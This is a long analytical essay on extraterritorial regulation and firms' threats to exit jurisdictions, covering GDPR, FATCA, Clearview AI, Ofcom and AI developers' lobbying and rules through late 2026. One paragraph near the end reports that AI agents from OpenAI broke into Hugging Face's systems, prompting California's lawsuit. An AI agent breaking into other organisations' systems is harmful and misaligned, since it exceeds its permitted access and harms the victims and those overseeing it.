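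The Constitution also stops American states from unduly restricting trade with one another. California bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, and from their offspring. The state imports nearly all its pork, so most of the affected farms are elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, two producers' groups argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that the Court upheld the ban and rejected any automatic rule against state laws that affect outsiders without discriminating against them. Denning's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) declares the old doctrine against extraterritorial state laws dead.

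Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the validity of a state's law on online services should depend partly on whether a site can reliably tell which state a user is in. A site that can do so can obey California's law for Californians and ignore it for everyone else. Good geolocation thus makes a strict law easier to defend in court but less likely to change what users elsewhere receive.

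### The GDPR: targeting and worldwide turnover

The GDPR combines a market-access condition with a fine that a firm can't shrink by keeping its European business small. For a company with no office in the EU, it works in three steps:

1. The regulator asks whether the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A website that Europeans merely happen to be able to open does not count as an offer. Prices in euros or delivery to France would suggest that it does.
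2. If the company meets either test, it owes Europeans the same duties as a European company would and must usually appoint a representative in the EU.
3. For the most serious breaches, the regulator can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose an American retailer sells €10 billion of goods a year, including €300 million in the EU. The maximum fine is €400 million, more than a year of its European sales. This is a strong reason to comply, but it can also be a reason to leave the European market. When the regulation took effect in 2018, several American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers, who brought in little advertising money.

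The largest fines have gone to companies with European headquarters in Ireland, such as Meta, which was fined €1.2 billion in 2023. These companies often delay payment for years by appealing, so an unpaid fine does not by itself show that a regulator cannot enforce it.

### FATCA: 30% of payments from the United States

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) is meant to stop Americans from hiding money in foreign banks. Congress could not send tax inspectors into a bank in Zurich, so it used payments that start in the United States:

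1. A foreign bank must look for accounts that belong to American taxpayers and report them every year.
2. If it does not, anyone in the United States who pays it certain kinds of income, such as interest or dividends, must withhold 30% and send the money to the tax authorities.
3. If the bank's own privacy laws forbid such reports, its government can sign an agreement with the United States. Under the usual version, the bank reports to its own government, which passes the data on.

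Suppose the Zurich bank receives $50 million a year in American interest and dividends, and reporting would cost it $2 million. If it refuses to report, it loses $15 million of that income to withholding. Turning away American customers would not avoid the penalty, because the withholding applies to any bank that doesn't take part. The bank would have to give up its American investments, and few sizable banks can do that.

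More than 100 governments signed agreements with the United States to implement the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. Banks complied even though the American authorities were slow to use the account data. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax reported that the Internal Revenue Service had spent nearly $380 million on the law and was still not ready to enforce it.

Americans who hide money abroad often invest it back in the United States, where it appears as foreign investment from a tax haven. Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle (2020) studied this investment to look for effects on tax evasion, and found that holdings of American shares from havens fell by $7.8–15.3 billion on average after FATCA. But they also found more investment in assets that banks don't report, such as houses and art, so some of the evasion probably changed form. Some foreign banks closed Americans'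 accounts to avoid the paperwork, which harmed ordinary expatriates.

### Export rules on foreign-made products

American export law can cover a foreign-made product that never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rules apply to products made with particular American technology or software, or in a plant with equipment derived from them. If such a product is going to a buyer or country on the relevant list, the seller needs an American licence, even to ship it from Taiwan to China.

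In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended these rules to chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had earned roughly a seventh of its revenue from that company the year before, stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended deliveries that September. TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, and its largest customer was Apple. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

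Seagate, which makes hard drives, decided that the rule did not cover its drives and sold Huawei about $1.1 billion worth after its two main competitors had stopped. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty. Seagate ran its business from California, so American officials could easily reach it.

Foreign companies can find other suppliers, but doing so is slow and expensive. In 2023, for example, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. The more often a government uses this power, the more reason these companies have to develop substitutes, so its reach may shrink with use, unlike that of a condition on sales.

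### Do strict rules spread?

None of these designs requires a firm to treat people elsewhere better. A firm may do so anyway, which is known as the Brussels effect. The GDPR is the best-studied case.

Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) compared the privacy policies of hundreds of American online services before and after the GDPR took effect. Many services with European users wrote separate terms for Europeans, or limited rights such as deletion to people in the EU, which shows that separate treatment was not too expensive for them. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide, which shows that a single standard was also feasible.

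A study of websites' behaviour points the other way. Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and counted their connections to outside technology providers, such as advertising networks. After the GDPR took effect, websites reduced these connections, including those aimed at audiences outside the EU. Because the regulation applied everywhere at once, the study has no wholly unaffected group for comparison, and other causes could explain some of the decline.

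The two findings are compatible. A service can easily check where a user lives before deciding whether to honour a deletion request. Removing a tracker from a page only for European visitors is more work, especially if the providers themselves have changed their products. The same regulation can therefore reduce tracking outside its jurisdiction without leading services to honour deletion requests there.

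To comply with an EU law, Apple put USB-C sockets on iPhones worldwide. When another EU law made it allow rival app stores in 2024, it allowed them in the EU but not in the United States. Different app-store rules for each market require mostly software and legal work, whereas making iPhones with a second kind of socket requires another production line.

Even physical goods can be easier to separate by market than their makers claim. The pork producers in *Ross* said that the supply chain would force most farmers to meet California's standard wherever they sold. Hannah Hawkins and two other economists found that the affected cuts became about 20% more expensive in California relative to the rest of the country after the ban took full effect. Such a large gap should not have opened if nearly all American pork had met the standard, so producers seem to have kept a separate supply for California.

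When a firm can easily offer different versions of a product in different markets, people outside the market with strict rules usually benefit only if their own governments pass similar laws. California passed such a law for privacy in 2018, and from 2020 many services that had given privacy rights only to Europeans had to give Californians some of them too.

### Clearview AI

All this assumes the firm wants to keep selling. Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photos of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database, mostly to police forces. It says it has over 60 billion photos. Many show Europeans, but the company does not need European customers.

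Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Noyb says Clearview ignored the fines and the authorities found no way to enforce them. Clearview says it has no premises or clients in France (Fortune, 2024).

The Dutch regulator went furthest, fining Clearview €30.5 million and issuing four orders that would effectively end its operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024). Clearview could owe another €5.1 million if it disobeyed. It lost its right to appeal because it did not object in time, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The regulator then warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal and considered penalising Clearview's directors personally. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal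 complaint in Austria that could expose executives to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Personal liability gives managers something to lose even when the company has nothing at stake, but mainly if they want to travel to Europe.

Clearview contested the £7.5 million fine that the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, imposed in 2022, as described in the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal thought lay outside the regulation.

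In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that the exclusion covers activities that states have reserved to themselves, and that a private company can't claim it merely because it works for a state. The tribunal also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting and sorting pictures for later use can count, even if no human is watching, and so can processing related to monitoring by somebody else. This reading would bring many companies that scrape the web within reach of the GDPR, even if they have no European customers.

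The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it. Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator, argues that Clearview must lose if it monitors people in the UK itself. No judgment had appeared by November. Even if the regulator wins, it will have to collect the money from a company in New York, where courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

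Clearview AI has argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Presumably the company can't easily pick out the British faces among the billions in its database. If so, the database is a rare digital product that is very hard to split by country, and a British order that Clearview had to obey could affect everyone in it.

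Clearview did make concessions in the United States, where it is based. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's strict biometric data law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private businesses nationwide. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people suing it a 23% stake in the company. American courts could reach its assets, which probably explains more of the difference between its response at home and abroad than the wording of the laws does.

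### The UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages and requires many other services to protect users from illegal content, wherever the provider is based. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to stop doing business with a site, or internet providers to block it.

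4chan, an American forum, became the test case. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*, Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering requests for information, and by July 2026 was demanding £520,000, to which 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. The judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator* reports that he thought the forums wanted to use American courts as a sword against Ofcom "rather than as a shield". Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any British judgment in the United States, and the forums could defend themselves then.

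Ofcom took this as recognition that it may investigate. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, claims the opinion shows that Ofcom would fare badly if it tried to collect a penalty. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the remarks he relies on were not needed to decide the case, so they are not binding. But they are consistent with American courts' usual reluctance to enforce foreign penalties.

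Ofcom's collection record is poor. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament on 20 October 2026 that companies had paid two of its eleven fines under the Act. One of the nine unpaid fines was under appeal and one was not yet overdue. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* gives her account of what those nine companies had done:

| Response of companies with unpaid fines | Number |
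|---|---|
| Blocked British visitors | 4 |
| Introduced age checks | 2 |
| Stayed available without reducing the risk | 3 |

So most of them paid nothing but changed what British users could see. Nine days later Dawes said nine of the eleven fined companies had added protections or withdrawn, one more than the earlier figures imply. Four more providers, fined a total of £875,000 late in 2026, have all blocked British visitors, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*.

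Fined companies are an unusual group because the most cooperative companies are never fined. Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* cites Ofcom's claim that the ten biggest pornography sites in the UK and most of the top 100 comply. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, says that its traffic fell by 77% and that by June 2026 non-compliant sites made up seven of the top ten search results for "free porn". Aylo has an interest in these figures because it wants the rules changed, and some of its lost visitors may now use software that hides their location. Still, the figures are consistent with leakage through rivals, in which users move to sites that don't comply.

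Geo-blocking also exposes a gap in Ofcom's powers. Ofcom's head of online safety explains in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that Ofcom can seek a disruption order only while a site is breaking its duties. A site that blocks British visitors is no longer in breach, so it can ignore its fine and keep its payment services. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom seek such orders for non-payment alone, and allowing orders that automatically extend to copies of a blocked site.

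### Why some firms obey and others don't

In 1996 the EU banned European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, and in 2018 it extended the ban to the Iran sanctions that the United States was restoring. The French oil company Total abandoned its Iranian gas project anyway, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. Total's case helps to separate the influence of a firm's home government from the influence of the firm's own needs.

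| Case | Need for the market | Assets within reach | Intermediary the firm depends on | Home government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign banks under FATCA | High | Payments from the US | American payers | Mostly cooperated | Widespread reporting |
| TSMC and Huawei | High | Some | American equipment makers | Did not resist | Ended deliveries |
| Total in Iran | High | Yes | American banks | Banned compliance | Left Iran |
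| Clearview in the EU | Low | None known | None known | Little involved | Ignored the fines |
| 4chan in the UK | Low | None | British internet providers, if a court orders a block | Bills in Congress | Has not paid |

In every row, the result corresponds to how much the firm needed the market, but these are famous disputes rather than a random sample. Firms that need a market more also tend to have assets and intermediaries that the state can reach, so five cases can't show how much each factor contributes. Clearview's conduct in the United States, its home country, suggests that assets matter separately, since it gave up most of its private customers nationwide after a lawsuit in one state.

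Intermediaries are useful because a government can enforce its rules through them without going to a foreign court. Under FATCA, an American payer that fails to withhold tax can become liable for it, so the US tax authorities can collect from the payer without Switzerland's help. Blocking by British internet providers is weaker because users can get round the block, and losing a British audience matters little to a site that earns little from it.

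Retaliation by the home government seems to matter most when the firm has little at stake abroad. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity from lawsuits, so that Americans could sue regulators such as Ofcom over their orders. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, reproduces Byrne's argument for the bills. Either law would strengthen 4chan's already comfortable position. A company with large British sales would gain much less, because Ofcom could still act against its money and customers in the UK. To protect that company, its home government would have to threaten something Britain values, such as trade, as it did over the global minimum tax.

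## The record of threats to leave

4chan can ignore Ofcom because it needs almost nothing from Britain. A company with large sales in a country has more to lose, but it can still threaten to leave and hope that the government drops the rule.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). *The Political Economy of Corporate Exit* (Kuo and Means, 2018) applies this to companies and governments, and stresses that exit makes voice more effective. Since 1994, more than half of the 32 teams in America's National Football League have used a possible move to Los Angeles to bargain with their home cities. The Indianapolis Colts suggested such a move, then got $620 million of state money for a new stadium and stayed.

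Companies sometimes threaten to leave for reasons other than getting looser rules or subsidies. Business executives in South Carolina warned that the state might lose jobs if it didn't raise its fuel tax to repair the roads, and the legislature raised the tax. In 2016, Georgia's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed businesses to turn away gay customers, after companies signalled that they would take their business elsewhere.

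Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought that companies often don't need to make a threat. Officials need jobs and tax revenue to stay in office, but private companies decide how much to invest and where, so officials try to keep them happy. He called this the privileged position of business, and later writers call it structural power. Good Authority, a political science site, illustrates it with a remark by the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who said before an election that there was a risk of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things". Those "other things" could include investing less without moving anywhere. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* adds that once companies have withheld investment and won concessions for restoring it, the threat alone may be enough next time.

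Business often loses, which would seldom happen if structural power were as strong as this suggests. Culpepper (2017), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, says earlier scholars struggled to explain these losses. He prefers to treat structural power as mutual dependence, which gives some companies leverage over the state and some states leverage over companies. Farrell and Newman, in *Structuring Power*, point out that politics partly determines a company's ability to leave. For example, once American states could tax the sales themselves, Amazon lost its reason to keep warehouses out of those states.

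### How far to believe a threat

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company would leave over a new rule, and the company then threatens to leave. Suppose also that companies that would leave always make this threat, and that companies that would stay make it half the time. Out of 100 such companies, all 10 that would leave make the threat, and so do 45 of the 90 that would stay. Of the 55 threats, 10 are sincere, so the regulator should raise its estimate from 10% to about 18%.

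The size of the increase depends on how often companies bluff. If every company that would stay also threatened to leave, the estimate should remain at 10%. If only 5% of them did, it should rise to 69%. A company usually loses little by bluffing, so a bare statement to a newspaper should raise the regulator's estimate only a little. Cancelling a lease or giving customers a closing date is better evidence, because a company that plans to stay would want to avoid the resulting losses.

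Even a threat that the regulator mostly disbelieves can work if the company is important enough. Suppose a rule is worth $30 million a year to the public if the company stays, and the company's departure would cost the region $100 million a year. The regulator should adopt the rule as long as the chance of departure is below about 23%, so it should proceed at 18%. If the departure would cost $300 million, the limit falls to about 9%. The regulator would then drop the rule even at its original estimate of 10%, before the company had said anything, which is roughly the situation Lindblom had in mind.

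### Public threats and their outcomes

The best-documented disputes mostly involve technology companies that threatened to withdraw a product.

| Dispute | What the firm wanted | What the firm did | What the government did | Did the firm return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Spain, 2014 | No compulsory fee for showing news extracts | Closed Google News but kept its search engine | Kept the fee until 2021, then let publishers negotiate individually | Yes, in 2022 |
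| Google, Australia, 2021 | No forced arbitration over payments to publishers | Threatened to withdraw its search engine, then signed deals with publishers | Passed the law with changes | Never left |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | The same | Blocked news | Added mediation and a notice period | Yes, after about a week |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | A limit on payments to publishers | Threatened to remove links to Canadian news | Accepted C$100 million a year | Never left |
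| Meta, Canada, 2023 | No duty to pay for news | Blocked news | Kept the law | No, still blocking news in late 2025 |
| Uber and Lyft, Austin, 2016 | No fingerprint checks on drivers | Stopped service after losing a local vote | Texas overrode the city's rule | Yes, in 2017 |
| Uber and Lyft, California, 2020 | To keep drivers as contractors | Threatened to shut down after a court order | An appeals court delayed the order, and voters then exempted the companies | Never left |
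| Uber and Lyft, Minneapolis, 2024 | A lower minimum rate for drivers | Announced a leaving date | The city delayed, and Minnesota set a lower rate statewide | Never left |
| Apple, UK, 2025 | No official access to encrypted backups | Withdrew the encryption option | Reportedly limited its demand to British users | Not by late 2025 |
| Tesla and others, Delaware, 2024–25 | More freedom for managers and controlling shareholders | Reincorporated in Texas or Nevada | Loosened its company law | No |

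A firm that withdraws a product loses the revenue from it, but can keep its staff where they are and usually reverse the decision in days. Uber and Lyft resumed service in Austin on the day the governor of Texas signed the new law. A firm that moves its headquarters can keep selling to the same customers, but it has to pay for the move and may lose employees who won't relocate. No firm in the table moved its headquarters or a research team because of the disputed rule.

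The companies mostly withdrew things that earned them little. Google News carried no advertising in Spain, and Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Early traffic data suggested that Canadians used Facebook about as much after the news block as before. Google threatened to give up much more in Australia, where its business brought in more than A$4 billion a year, mostly from advertising. Microsoft told the Australian government that Bing could replace Google's search engine, and Google stayed. Austin is the main exception, because rides were Uber and Lyft's whole business, but it was only one of the hundreds of cities they served.

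Most of the governments made concessions, though few dropped the rule entirely. The Minneapolis ordinance would have guaranteed a driver $24.20 for a trip of 10 miles and 20 minutes, and the state law that replaced it guarantees $19. If Canada was right that Google would owe C$172 million a year under the draft rules, Google saved about two-fifths of that by threatening to remove news. Australian publishers got their deals, but Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew the ones it had signed.

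In several cases the companies won by turning to voters or another government. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum in Austin and lost, then got what they wanted from the Texas legislature. A city is an especially weak opponent because a state can overrule it. In California the two companies turned to the state's voters, and together with other gig companies spent about $200 million on the campaign. The American government helped Apple by pressing Britain to drop its demand for data on Americans.

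### Delaware's 2025 law

Delaware faced a different threat, since companies can leave it by moving only their registration. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion, and Musk urged other companies not to incorporate there. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move its registration to Texas. Early in 2025 Dropbox reincorporated in Nevada, and the press reported that Meta was considering leaving Delaware.

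A tiny fraction of the roughly two million businesses registered in Delaware had left. But incorporation fees and taxes supply more than a quarter of the state's revenue, and big companies pay much more than small ones. In March 2025, the governor signed a law, introduced about five weeks earlier, that makes it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with a controlling shareholder. Most such deals are now protected if either independent directors or the other shareholders approve them through a fair process, whereas earlier case law generally required both approvals for the strongest protection. The law also limits which internal records shareholders can demand.

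Companies kept leaving Delaware. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced its move to Nevada that July, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced one to Texas in November. The CLS Blue Sky Blog was still linking to news of reincorporations a year later. These departures show that it takes little to put pressure on a state that gets part of its revenue from registrations. They don't prove that the concession failed, because more companies might have left if Delaware had kept its old law. A count of departures also can't settle whether shareholders gained, which is the old dispute between Cary and Winter.

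### Subsidies and bank headquarters

Research on location subsidies is less selective, because it covers many firms that never made the news. American states offer these subsidies to attract or keep companies, and in 2014 a typical state spent the equivalent of nearly 40% of its corporate tax revenue on them. In 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that a typical subsidy probably changes the decision of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive one. By that estimate, at least three-quarters of them would have chosen the same place without it.

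Kuo and Means describe how Tesla got seven states to compete for a battery factory in 2014. Tesla gave them three weeks to prepare offers, and Nevada won with a package worth $1.4 billion, or more than $200,000 for each of 6,500 promised jobs. If the package had a 25% chance of deciding the location, the expected cost per job gained was about $860,000. The chance may well have been higher, since the subsidy was far larger than the typical one. The factory was also new, and a company that hasn't yet built anything in a state loses almost nothing by going elsewhere. Kuo and Means suspect, though, that officials worry more about losing jobs they already have.

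Bartik's range doesn't apply directly to regulation, because a firm may care more about a strict rule than about a typical subsidy. But it suggests that officials often pay to prevent departures that would not have happened.

British banks repeatedly threatened to leave after the financial crisis. Moore complained in *Hong Kong has shown the world how to call the banks' bluff* that these threats worked, and that HSBC was among the loudest even though its Hong Kong listing already made it disclose what its five top earners were paid. In April 2015 HSBC announced a formal review of whether to move its headquarters out of London. That July the government said it would cut the tax on banks' balance sheets and eventually stop charging it on their foreign business, although it also added a surcharge on bank profits. HSBC decided to stay in February 2016.

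The larger reforms went ahead. Hindmoor and Bell, in *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*, describe a significant tightening of capital rules that the banks fiercely resisted. They attribute it to changes in political leaders' beliefs, new arrangements within the state and the public argument over banking. Individual banks won concessions on the rule that separates high-street banking from riskier business, but most of that reform survived. In a 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Ilya Beylin called the threat of financial firms moving "real but exaggerated", which fits the British record.

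### Threats that leave no record

The table covers only threats that became public, and these are unrepresentative of threats in general. A minister who gives in after a private phone call has no reason to announce it, and the company has no reason to go to the press. Public threats are therefore more likely to come from disputes in which a private warning failed or the company wanted voters to hear the threat.

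Public threats may be a poor guide to how often threats work, because companies also make threats in private. If governments gave in to 10 of 50 public threats and 40 of 50 private ones, newspaper readers would see a 20% success rate when the true rate was 50%. But officials may also ignore many private threats, so it is hard to know whether the public record understates or overstates the success rate. British law can also require secrecy. It barred Apple from revealing the order about its backups, which became public only through a leak.

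The companies' motives can be unclear as well. Apple may have withdrawn its encryption option simply because it could not both keep offering it and obey the order. A company that says it would have to leave may be making a threat, making a prediction or describing what the law requires, and its wording may not show which.

### AI companies' threats

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made one of these ambiguous statements in London on 24 May 2023, when he said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). According to DW, he said the draft would overregulate but OpenAI would try to comply, and that he had heard the draft was going to be "pulled back".

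European politicians treated this as a threat. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for industry, said there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that systems that couldn't meet basic requirements weren't fit for the European market. Altman had spent the week meeting leading politicians in five European countries but had not visited Brussels, where officials were working on the Act (Daily Sabah, 2023). Two days after his remark, he wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

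The threat was never very believable. The Decoder (2023) notes that OpenAI was unlikely to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with duties for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had quietly lobbied the year before against classifying such models as high-risk by default, and that the Parliament's text did not classify them that way. That lobbying may have helped the company more than the remark in London did.

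Companies made a vaguer claim against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so the veto is poor evidence that the warning worked. A year later he signed a lighter law on transparency, and no leading developer left California in response.

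OpenAI had a stronger reason to consider leaving in 2025. It wanted to become a more conventional for-profit company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were investigating whether this would violate charity law. *OpenAI Executives Rattled by Campaigns to Derail For-Profit Restructuring*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the *Hindustan Times*, says that about $19 billion of funding from investors depended on the change. People familiar with the discussions told the *Journal* that OpenAI had talked about leaving California as a last resort. The company told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

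With $19 billion at stake, even a very expensive move might have been worth it. But OpenAI's researchers were concentrated in San Francisco, and moving its offices would not have ended the investigation by Delaware, where it was incorporated. OpenAI put most of its effort into lobbying and concessions. It hired advisers close to Newsom, pledged $50 million to non-profit and community groups, and agreed to leave its non-profit parent in control. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware* reports that neither attorney general objected to the final plan after OpenAI made commitments about its governance. Altman then wrote that he had told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

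Some companies emphasize what a country could gain by giving them the rules they want. In a consultation that closed in February 2025, the UK government proposed letting developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. OpenAI asked for a broad exception without the opt-out, and said the UK had a chance to become the AI capital of Europe. This is not a threat to leave, but it prompts officials to think about where the investment will go if they refuse. By the end of 2025 the government had not legislated either way.

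Other firms challenge rules in court, as xAI did in April 2026 when it sued Colorado over the state's new AI law (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*). The law would require developers of systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending to disclose information and reduce risks. xAI argued that this violated its freedom of speech and asked a federal judge to block the law. If it won, it would escape the rule without losing any customers in Colorado.

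A related argument is that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race, even if no company would move. OpenAI, for instance, warned the American government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Officials can't test this argument by asking whether a company could afford to leave, because the predicted harm is that the country loses to foreign rivals while the company stays. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) counters that leads in AI don't last long enough to justify the sacrifice, and cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That weakens the case for deregulation as a route to a lasting lead, but it also means that foreign rivals are close enough to take over business if a rule slows American companies down.

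By late 2026 California had much more to lose from a departure. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state had attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry that year, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Few governments depend so heavily on two companies. The article puts California's share of American venture capital at about 90%, but it also reports that the state received three times as much as all other states combined, which would be 75%.

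Bonta sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November, over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI objected that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. In the statement, OpenAI promised to keep working with Bonta's office and did not mention leaving.

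A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had gone further and urged Newsom to give the state the power to seek court orders against seriously dangerous models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The state could use that power against Anthropic's own models, though the power would also bind competitors that spend less on safety.

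## What AI developers have done where rules differ

By late 2026 the EU, China and a few American states had binding rules for frontier AI developers.

| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
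| California, S.B. 53 | Not stated; in practice, offices, assets or customers in California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
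| China, interim measures on generative AI | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Control content and use lawful training data; pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service, or blocking if it comes from abroad | August 2023 |

Illinois approved a similar law, S.B. 315, in 2026, which also requires developers to hire outside evaluators. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models.

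None of the rules in the table depends on where a company is incorporated, so adding a foreign parent company would not free a developer from them. In New York any one of the three conditions is enough for the rule to apply, so a developer with no staff there would still have to withdraw its models from the state to escape it. A developer with €30 billion of annual turnover could owe penalties of up to €900 million in the EU, but up to $1 million per violation in California.

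The main duties are similar across jurisdictions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six American state bills with the EU's code of practice and two voluntary schemes. Under all of them, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation. But a company that has written one safety framework can reuse most of it elsewhere, so it has less to gain from moving than the number of separate laws suggests.

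CSIS also finds that the strictest American proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. If complying costs a developer little, we can't infer from its decision to stay how it would respond to an expensive rule.

### The territorial scope of the AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This is a market-access condition, so a San Francisco developer that sells access to its model in France would still have to comply if it moved its headquarters and data centres to Singapore.

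Selling a model in the EU triggers the duties, but some of them concern what the developer did during training. For example, the developer must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. According to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that are not binding on their own), this duty applies wherever the training took place. So a company that trained a model in the United States on the books Google scanned there would still need a copyright policy that meets EU standards before selling the model in Europe.

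Article 2 goes further for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is intended for use in the EU. If a German employer paid an Indian contractor to rank job applicants with a system that nobody sells in Europe, the Act would cover the contractor. Most duties for such high-risk uses don't start until December 2027, however.

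The article exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that trains a model purely for its own research may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it does the work in Paris.

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model. Models already on the market when the duties began are safe from enforcement until August 2027, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

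### Releases delayed or withheld in Europe

A developer can avoid a market's rules on sales without moving its operations, by releasing a model there late or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research institute GovAI, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

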